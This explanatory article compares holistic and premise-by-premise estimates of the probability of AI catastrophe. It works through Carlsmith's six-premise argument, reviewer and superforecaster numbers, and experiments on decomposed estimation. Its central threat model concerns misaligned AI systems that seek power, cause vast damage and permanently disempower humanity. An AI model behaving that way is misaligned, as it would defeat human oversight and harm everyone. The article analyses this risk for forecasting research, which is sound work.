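# Holistic and Premise-by-Premise Estimates of the Probability of AI Catastrophe

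## Two ways to reach a probability of AI catastrophe

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to wipe out humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Researchers, company leaders and forecasters publish these estimates, often under the name p(doom), and people on all sides of AI policy debates cite them. People arrive at them in two ways. A holistic estimate is a single judgment of the probability of the whole event. Psychologists also call it a direct, global or unaided estimate. A decomposed estimate combines separate judgments about parts of the question, usually by breaking the route to catastrophe into several claims, called premises, and multiplying their probabilities. The same person's holistic and decomposed estimates often differ.

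Most of the numbers reported in the press are holistic. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, along with a warning that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

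These people do not all mean the same event. Some mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe", which Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines roughly as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilization. Some forecasting projects count deaths instead. The top category in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI models make the forecasts, is disasters that kill a tenth of the world's population. "AI catastrophe" covers all of these outcomes but not lesser harms such as job losses or misinformation. Estimates also depend on the deadline. According to Harford, the Outlook's figure for its top category is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. A holistic estimate of 10% and a premise-by-premise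 estimate of 5% conflict only if both are for the same event by the same date.

### The rules for putting the parts together

Decomposition is much older than the worry about AI. Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis (the formal study of choice under uncertainty), called it "the spirit of decision analysis" in a 1968 book, and *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) starts from that remark. Raiffa's advice, quoted at more length in a CIA (1999) chapter on handling complex problems, was to split a hard problem into simpler ones, think clearly about each, and join the results with "a logical glue". MacGregor and Armstrong illustrate the appeal with the example of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea what its yearly circulation would be, but they know more than they first think, because they would readily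 say that it is more than 1,000 and less than 100 million.

There are two rules for combining probabilities, and both use conditional probability. The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B assuming A is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A).

The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) uses an example with two days of weather. A forecaster assigns a probability of 0.4 to rain on the first day, and 0.8 to rain on the second day if it rains on the first. The probability of rain on both days is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The second factor must be the conditional probability. If rain on the second day had an overall probability of 0.5 and the forecaster multiplied by that instead, the result would be 0.2, which is too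 low because wet days tend to follow wet days. Carlsmith's argument about AI applies the same rule to six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it.

The law of total probability covers an event that can come about whether or not some other thing happens:

P(A) = P(A|X)P(X) + P(A|not X)P(not X)

Lindley and colleagues apply it to the chance of a major American energy crisis (A), with an oil embargo as X. Suppose an embargo has a probability of 0.2, and a crisis has a probability of 0.7 with an embargo and 0.1 without one. The probability of a crisis is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22.

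Estimates of AI risk can go wrong when people treat the probability of one route to catastrophe as the total probability of catastrophe. An event is conjunctive if several things must all happen, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. A product of premises is the probability of one conjunctive route. Suppose that the premises together guarantee a catastrophe, and that their product is 5%. If there is also a 2% chance of catastrophe when at least one premise fails, the law of total probability gives 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95, or about 6.9%. The product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, as Carlsmith accepts for the six premises. Leaving out the other routes may explain part of the gap between a person's holistic and premise-by-premise estimates, even if neither involves an error of judgment.

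### Why the mathematics cannot settle the dispute

A set of probability judgments is coherent if it agrees with the laws of probability. For a coherent judge, the two methods must give the same answer, because the two sides of each rule are the same quantity written in two ways. Such a judge could estimate the probability of an energy crisis by thinking about oil embargoes, new methods of using solar power (another split that Lindley and colleagues suggest), or the whole situation at once. The answer would be the same each time, provided that every split covered all the routes to the crisis.

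Real people do not always give coherent probabilities. In the weather example, the forecaster who has said 0.4 and 0.8 goes on to give 0.2 for rain on both days, instead of 0.32. The forecaster could restore coherence equally well by raising the 0.2 to 0.32, lowering the conditional probability to 0.5, or lowering the chance of rain on the first day to 0.25. Experts in probability make such mistakes too. One of the paper's three authors estimated how another would die, giving 33% for heart failure, 27% for cancer, 23% for any other disease and 12% for causes that are not natural, which add up to 95% instead of 100%.

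Lindley and colleagues compare the judge to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances do not fit together. Nobody in that position doubts plane geometry; the surveyor asks which measurements to trust, and how much. The same goes for a person with a holistic 20% and a decomposed 3%. Both sides of the dispute accept the chain rule. They disagree about which questions fallible people answer better, the one large question or the several small ones. (The surveyor does have one advantage, which is that it is easy to measure again. A person asked twice for the same probability tends to remember the first answer.)

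The argument for decomposition is that someone with no intuition about the whole question can still apply what they know about chips, training methods or politics to the relevant premise. Decomposition also lets people see where they disagree, as the couple in the CIA chapter do by scoring cars on attributes such as price and styling.

The case for holistic judgment is that it can draw on evidence that bears on none of the listed premises, including, some argue, evidence that the judge cannot put into words. A list of premises is a guess about what matters, and anything it omits has no effect on the product of the premises' probabilities.

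### Kinds of error and how to measure them

Coherence is a weak test, since a person can be coherent and badly wrong. A second test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a two-thirds chance of rain on many days, and it rains on two thirds of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If it rains on only half of them, the forecasts may still be useful, because a listener who knows the record can read "two thirds" as "one half".

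That sort of error is a bias. It is systematic, and someone who knows about it can correct for it. Random error, or noise, has no predictable direction. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, separate the two with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. With no further information, the right answer is 0.25. A biased forecaster, who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, will say 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in every round. A noisy forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first of the two flips. This person says 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail, which averages out at 0.25, but each answer depends on a toss that has nothing to do with the game.

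The difference between bias and random error matters when probabilities are multiplied. The biased forecaster overestimates the probability of each flip by a fifth, so the product is 44% too high. MacGregor and Armstrong use the same arithmetic (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44) to warn about errors that run in the same direction. Independent random errors can partly cancel, since the estimate for one premise may be too high and another too low. Averaging over many people also reduces random error, but not shared bias.

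Researchers often measure such errors in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 99% has about 4.6. The values for 10% and 1% are about −2.2 and −4.6. The scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, so a drop from 1% to 0.1%, which is less than one percentage point, is as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 91%. Lindley and colleagues prefer the scale partly because they find it more reasonable to assume errors of constant size in log-odds than in percentages. In one of their examples, a person whose real opinion is 50% might report anything from 27% to 73%. An error of the same size in log-odds around a real opinion of 5% would give reports from about 2% to 13%. Several of the published figures for AI catastrophe fall within that range.

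To score accuracy, forecasters mostly use a quadratic rule that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

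Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

The score also picks up something that calibration misses. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten forecasts for a period in which it rained three times. Somebody who said 0.3 on every occasion would have been perfectly calibrated, but no help at all in telling the wet occasions from the dry ones. That person's score would have been 0.21 on the modern scale, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.095. (Brier's own figures are 0.42 and 0.19, because the original version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain.)

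### Why one event cannot show which method was right

Suppose that one person multiplies their premises to get a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070, another person holistically estimates 30%, and no catastrophe happens by then. The 5% estimate has a squared error of 0.0025 and the 30% estimate has one of 0.09. The 5% would get the same score if it came from a multiplication error. The result also wouldn't refute the 30%, since events correctly given a 30% probability fail to happen 70% of the time. Lindley and colleagues, writing about the weather, say that there is no way to validate a single judgment. Satopää and colleagues add that it is hard, and arguably impossible, to tell bias from noise on a single event. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts after it happened. The usual remedy for vague forecasts is to make them specific, set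 a deadline and wait, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

A forecaster's record on other questions gives only limited support to their estimate of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that AI extinction has no reference class, or set of similar past events from which to take a frequency, and that skill at predicting elections is therefore no evidence of skill here. They also show that scores are poor at detecting errors about rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to identify the better forecaster reliably.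 A forecaster could therefore habitually assign 1% to one-in-a-million risks without any real track record revealing the error.

Evidence about the two methods therefore has to come from questions with known answers, and from enough of them to reveal patterns in the errors. MacGregor and Armstrong had some people estimate quantities such as the world's annual wheat production directly and had others estimate the parts, then checked the results against almanacs and fact books. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to this evidence too, because estimating wheat production is not much like forecasting superintelligence, but it has less force here than against a forecaster's track record. Such an experiment only needs to show how people go wrong when they judge a whole or multiply its parts, not that anyone is good at predicting AI. Some of those errors plausibly come from how people handle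 probabilities on any subject.

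## AI catastrophe estimated both ways

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of an estimate of AI catastrophe, but some people have estimated the risk by both methods, which shows how far apart the two figures are. Most of these comparisons start from the six premises that Carlsmith published in 2021 as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

### Six premises and a product of 5%

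The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also understand with reasonable accuracy what they could gain from having power over people. In this argument, such a system is misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways that nobody intended.

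| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, assuming the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
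| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure comes from separate forecasts of AI progress, and Carlsmith invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. The 20% doubt about incentives is mainly the chance that collections of narrow systems will do work that seems to need an agent with plans. On the third premise, Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power under any conditions. But a system only has to behave well in the conditions it meets, and tests should catch many badly behaved systems before anyone deploys them.

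The fourth probability rises back to 65% because it assumes the second and third premises. If misaligned systems are easier to build than aligned ones and tempting to use, somebody will probably use them, although earlier, smaller accidents might frighten people into stopping. The fifth is lower because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than the end of human control. Carlsmith admits he has not thought very much about the sixth.

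Carlsmith's product ranges from about 1% with low-end values for the premises to about 40% with high-end values. Even his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the premises, so nobody can check the revised estimate by multiplication. Fairly small increases would be enough, since raising the first five premises to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% gives a product of 10%.

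Carlsmith also warns of three ways an argument with many premises can mislead. When judging later premises, people may not fully imagine that the earlier ones are true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the product. This is part of what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. Carlsmith does not think these problems make a direct forecast better, because someone who forecasts the conclusion in one step can overlook how many things have to happen first.

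As a partial check, he recast the argument in three premises. He gives 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to deployed, misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which also rounds to 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he was used to thinking in six premises and deliberately tried to keep the two versions consistent. They are still slightly inconsistent, because the shorter version requires less (it does not need strong incentives, for instance) and so its probability should be at least the longer version's 5.1%. The difference is small enough to come from rounding.

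Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, such as one caused by a dangerous system that someone builds out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The addition does not cover catastrophes in which people use obedient AI systems for terrible ends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a similar term for existential outcomes that do not involve a specified civilization-scale catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power.

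Some readers rejected the 5% without disputing a particular premise. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post in which Carlsmith first shared the argument, one commenter wrote that "the world just looks like the kind of world" where such a catastrophe happens. The commenter thought that ending up about 94% confident of the opposite required some mistake in methodology. This uses a holistic judgment to test a decomposed one. The commenter recognised that a decomposed estimate could also test a holistic one, since a story made of many steps can seem likelier than it is.

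Carlsmith replied that almost any story of this kind of catastrophe involves the last three premises and that the first is not very demanding, so any missing routes are probably ones in which the second or third premise is false. He doubted that these routes accounted for more than about half of the risk. Even if they accounted for half, the total would only be about 10%.

### Other people's numbers for the same premises

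Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own probabilities, and twelve let it publish their answers. The table shows the ten who gave a definite number for at least five of the six premises. Each product is the result of multiplying the premise probabilities in that row, and the last column is the reviewer's own overall figure for 2070.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall |
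|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
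| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The other two reviewers were an anonymous computer scientist, whose overall figure was below 0.001%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose figure was above 77%. The median of the twelve overall figures is just under 3%.

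Estimating each premise separately reveals disagreements that the totals hide. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrive at about 2%, so they would have appeared to agree in a holistic survey. But Wallace doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and thinks they would very probably do great damage if they were misaligned and tempting to deploy. The engineer is almost sure that the systems are coming and almost as sure that they will not do that much damage. Thorstad's tiny figure comes mostly from two premises, estimated at 0.1% and 0.5%. Using Carlsmith's 40% for both would raise it to 0.7%.

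Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He later decided that he had set the fourth premise's probability too low and raised his estimate to about 4%. Their agreement is slightly stronger evidence because Shah hadn't seen Carlsmith's figures first.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used the three-premise version and gave 85%, 95% and 95%. The product is 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's. Since both of them multiplied the same three premises, the choice of method does not explain that gap. The timelines premise accounts for a factor of only 1.3. The difficulty of alignment accounts for 2.7, and the chance that misaligned systems then cause a catastrophe for almost 5. (The two did not have quite the same thing in mind, because Soares was thinking of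 a broader class of dangerous systems than Carlsmith's definition covers.)

Even so, Soares thought the 77% was somewhat too low, because his quick estimates probably did not correct enough for the multiple-stage fallacy and because some catastrophes would not satisfy all three premises. He attributed most of the remaining chance of survival to the possibility of having more time than he expected, and told Carlsmith that the odds would be much better if human-level AI arrived after 2070.

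Kokotajlo's row has the widest gap between a product and an overall figure, 44% against 65%, and he too was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. The two numbers are consistent if he believes there is a 38% chance of catastrophe even when at least one premise is false, because 0.44 + 0.38 × 0.56 is about 0.65. That is a high probability for catastrophes the argument doesn't cover, but only he could say whether he believes it. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for the six premises together and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, which implies a 7% to 14% chance of catastrophe when at least one premise is false.

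### The Good Judgment exercise

Most of the reviewers had already thought about AI risk, and many worked on it. To get a different group's view, Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters, people with unusually good records in past forecasting competitions, about the same premises. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered separately, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts. They then moved to a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and where other superforecasters added their views. In May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

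| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
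| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall estimate | | 0.3% | 1% |

After discussion, the superforecasters gave the first three premises a joint probability of about 42%, twice Carlsmith's. Their lower overall probability comes entirely from the last three premises, where the product of their medians is 0.5% and his is about 25%. They expected people to build systems that would be hard to align, but to stop those systems from doing very much harm.

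The difference between the bottom two rows of the table is not evidence of a mistake. The product of several medians need not equal the median of the products, because the median for each premise ignores which answers came from the same person. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first gives 90% and 10%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. The median for each premise is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. The three individual products are 9%, 25% and 9%, and their median is 9%. The product of the medians can also be the smaller figure. If the answers are 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%, the product of the medians is 4%, while the median of the products is 18%.

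In the table, the product of the medians was three times the median overall estimate in 2022 but only a fifth of it in 2023. Twenty of the forecasters in the first round answered all six premises, and the median of their individual products is about 0.14%. The same round therefore yields 0.9%, 0.3% or 0.14%, depending on how one summarises it, so "the superforecasters' product" is ambiguous unless the method is specified.

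The superforecasters also directly estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it had lost control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in every area), assuming that AGI exists by 2070. Their median was 6%. That is six times the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's argument and about thirty times the product of their medians for its premises, so at first sight the group seem to have given a low figure for the parts and a high one for the whole.

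Different assumptions, rather than different methods, may explain most of that contrast. The 6% is conditional on AGI existing, while the 1% includes the possibility that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Dividing the 1% by the 80% given to the first premise yields a rough estimate of 1.3% if APS systems can be built by then. AGI may also be a more demanding condition, since the group gave it only a 40% chance by 2070, compared with 80% for APS systems. Multiplying that 40% by the 6% gives a 2.4% chance of AGI by 2070 followed by a catastrophe by 2200.

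The deadlines are also 130 years apart. If AGI arrived in 2050 and the 6% were spread evenly over the next 150 years, only 0.8 percentage points would fall before 2070, less than the 1.3% from the premises. If most of the danger came in the first few years after AGI, the later deadline would explain very little of the difference between the superforecasters' two answers, and they would be hard to reconcile. The group medians are not enough to tell which timing the forecasters had in mind.

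The individual answers from 2022 offer a better test, since each forecaster gave an overall probability as well as one for each of the six premises. Eighteen gave a definite number for all seven. For thirteen of these, the overall figure equals the product of the premises, apart from rounding, which suggests that they multiplied the premises to get it. Their answers are coherent but include no separate holistic estimate to compare with the product. A fourteenth forecaster's published numbers are averages of two sets of answers, so no comparison is possible.

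The other four gave overall figures that differ from their products:

| Forecaster | Product of the six premises | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Non-expert 6's answers are incoherent on any reading, because the product of the premise probabilities is a lower bound on the overall probability, and this forecaster's overall figure is below it. The other three forecasters' answers could be coherent if they meant their overall figures to include other routes to catastrophe, although AI expert 9 would then have to attribute nearly all of the risk to those routes. AI expert 4 more likely misread the question. This forecaster's last three answers were 7%, 5% and 6%, followed by 5% overall, as one would expect from someone who gave each stage's total probability instead of its probability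 given that the earlier stages had happened.

Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move far toward the superforecasters' estimates. He found few of their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how much to defer to their numbers on such long-range questions. He also regarded the sixth premise, which they put at 40%, as largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record carries less weight.

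### Holistic figures since 2023

The most widely quoted holistic figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. They asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered this version, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median happens to match Carlsmith's product, but the survey question is broader, since it has no deadline and covers every way AI could bring about the outcome.

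In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question, word for word, in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the estimate for a typical model rising from 7% at the low end of the price range to 13% at the high end. The models' answers vary far less than the researchers' do, but Kauk doubts that the models' judgments are independent. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the published polls were probably in their training data. The 10% is therefore better read as a reflection of human holistic estimates than as a new estimate.

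The average estimate depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from the one above. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The audience was not a random sample, since its members had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. But the organisers also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the first survey, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to who was asked.

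Estimates from well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists more than 95% for Yudkowsky, over 80% for the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, and 46%, 20% and less than 0.01% for the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, respectively. Sources sometimes give different figures for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses 50%.

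Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, also offer a newer multi-premise formula. They define p₁ as the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans. Then p₂ is the probability that it takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p₄ that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them when circumstances change. Each assumes the ones before it. There are two routes to disaster, so they add two products:

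p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

A single chain of premises would leave out the second term. If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route has a probability of 12.5% and the second 6.25%. The total risk is then about 19%, and an estimate that included only the first route would miss a third of it.

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for their four premises, so they chose values that reproduce existing holistic figures. Their values are therefore not a second set of decomposed estimates to compare with the six-premise ones. For Bengio's 20%, they use 50% throughout. For the 10% to 25% of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, they use 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, which gives just under 20%. They stress that readers should not attribute these values to Bengio or Amodei. The exercise shows that very different beliefs can produce the same holistic number. The first set of values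 implies an even chance that transformative AI never arrives, while the second implies that it certainly arrives but probably does not take over.

### Separating method from people, deadline and definition

These figures vary for at least four reasons, only one of which is the choice between holistic and decomposed estimation. Isolating the effect of that choice would require asking the same people for both kinds of estimate, for the same event by the same date, without letting them calculate one from the other. None of the AI estimates quite meets these conditions, but some studies hold enough fixed to show how large the other effects can be.

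Estimates depend heavily on who makes them. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, which is a difference of more than 160-fold, or 5.3 units of log-odds. Kokotajlo's two estimates, 44% and 65%, differ by only 0.9 units. Method can matter as much as that difference between groups for a few individuals (AI expert 4's two estimates differ by 6.6 units, though probably because of a misreading). But when one person's product differs from another person's holistic estimate, the difference usually comes mainly from the people rather than the method.

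The deadline makes a smaller but still important difference. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the same institute asked about AI disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median was 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The figures for experts in the relevant fields were 0.35%, 5% and 12%. With the same method, extending the deadline from 2050 to 2100 almost tripled the superforecasters' estimate and a little more than doubled the experts'.

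Later premises in the chain describe increasingly severe outcomes, so the running product gives a probability for each definition of catastrophe. Carlsmith's running product is 14% for a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI and about 5% for both permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe. For the superforecasters after discussion, the same products are roughly 10%, 0.5% and 0.2%. One could therefore report that Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree or that they differ by a factor of 25, depending on which outcome counts as a catastrophe. When a holistic question leaves "doom" undefined, respondents can give probabilities for outcomes of different severity.

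With these things held constant, a person's two figures can show that their estimates are inconsistent, but not which estimate should change. To make them consistent, Non-expert 6 could raise the overall figure from 12% to 16% or lower the probability of disempowerment from 20% to 15%. A match between the two figures doesn't show that either is right. Thorstad's product and overall figure are both 0.00002%, while Lifland's are both 30%.

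Early results now bear on one part of the argument. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. Forecasters underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated it most. Forecasters have since come to expect advanced AI much sooner. In May 2023, the superforecasters in the Good Judgment exercise gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043. By April 2026, according to Growiec and Prettner, the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus put the arrival of transformative AI in 2032.

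Correcting for this by treating the first premise as certain raises Carlsmith's product only from 5.1% to 7.9%, and the product of the superforecasters' medians only from 0.2% to 0.26%. The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith mainly about what happens after people deploy misaligned systems, and their errors in forecasting benchmarks are only indirect evidence about that.

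## When breaking an estimate into parts reduces error

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared decomposed and direct estimates on questions with known answers. Decomposition greatly improved some estimates, made others worse and left many about as accurate as before. Much of the effect depends on how the parts are combined. Most of the favourable results come from estimating quantities or averaging probabilities, whereas Carlsmith's estimate and others like it multiply probabilities.

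### Large, unfamiliar quantities

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for estimating a quantity by multiplying its parts. The quantity should be hard to estimate directly. People's estimates of the parts should have smaller relative errors than their direct estimates of the quantity. The errors in the parts should not have strong positive correlations, because errors in the same direction compound when people multiply the parts. Negative correlations are best because the errors then offset each other.

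They expected the method to help most with very large numbers that people do not already know, because people have little feel for them. For example, a 1975 paper by Armstrong and two colleagues misprinted the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the misprint, and nobody questioned it.

Older data fit this expectation. In a 1988 experiment by MacGregor and two colleagues, direct estimates of six large and uncertain quantities, such as American gasoline use, were typically off by a factor of 99, while decomposed estimates were off by a factor of 3. For five smaller quantities on which people agreed more closely, such as the number of physicians, direct estimates were more accurate, with a typical error factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for decomposed estimates.

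For their own experiment, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and assigned them at random to estimate quantities directly or in parts. The participants made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. The error ratio in the table is the estimate or the correct answer, whichever is larger, divided by the other, so a perfect estimate has a ratio of 1.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, decomposed |
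|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 3.71 inches | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area | 3.5 million square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million pairs | 19.95 | 15.85 |
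| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 124 million pairs | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| World wheat production per year | 4.2 billion bushels | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition lowered the error ratio by a median of 19.78 on the six large quantities and raised it by a median of 4.58 on the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the first result as roughly a 20-fold improvement, but 19.78 is the difference between two ratios, not a factor. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold on the large quantities and shows that decomposition made the median small one about 1.5 times worse. The results were clear enough to rule out chance for only three of the large quantities (area, car accidents and wheat) and two of the small ones (a gain for the coin and a loss for Argentine immigrants).

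The Argentine problem met neither the second condition nor the third. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000 immigrants a year, which included the right answer, while the middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. People were typically off by a factor of two on the US population, one of the parts, so most of the error must have come from the other parts. Estimates of each part varied as much as direct guesses at the total, and the errors were not independent, so multiplying compounded them. In the wheat problem, people found the parts easier to estimate than the total, and the error ratio fell from 46 to 7.

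Decomposition also made people slightly less overconfident. Those who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. Those who worked through the parts expected 32.6% of their answers to be that close, and 9.0% were.

Other experiments on quantities gave mixed results. In a 1993 study of probability distributions for uncertain quantities, Hora, Dodd and Hora asked questions such as how much one drug store chain sold in Hawaii in 1986. MacGregor and Armstrong report that decomposed estimates were more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits. This agrees with their own finding about large numbers, but three quantities is a small sample.

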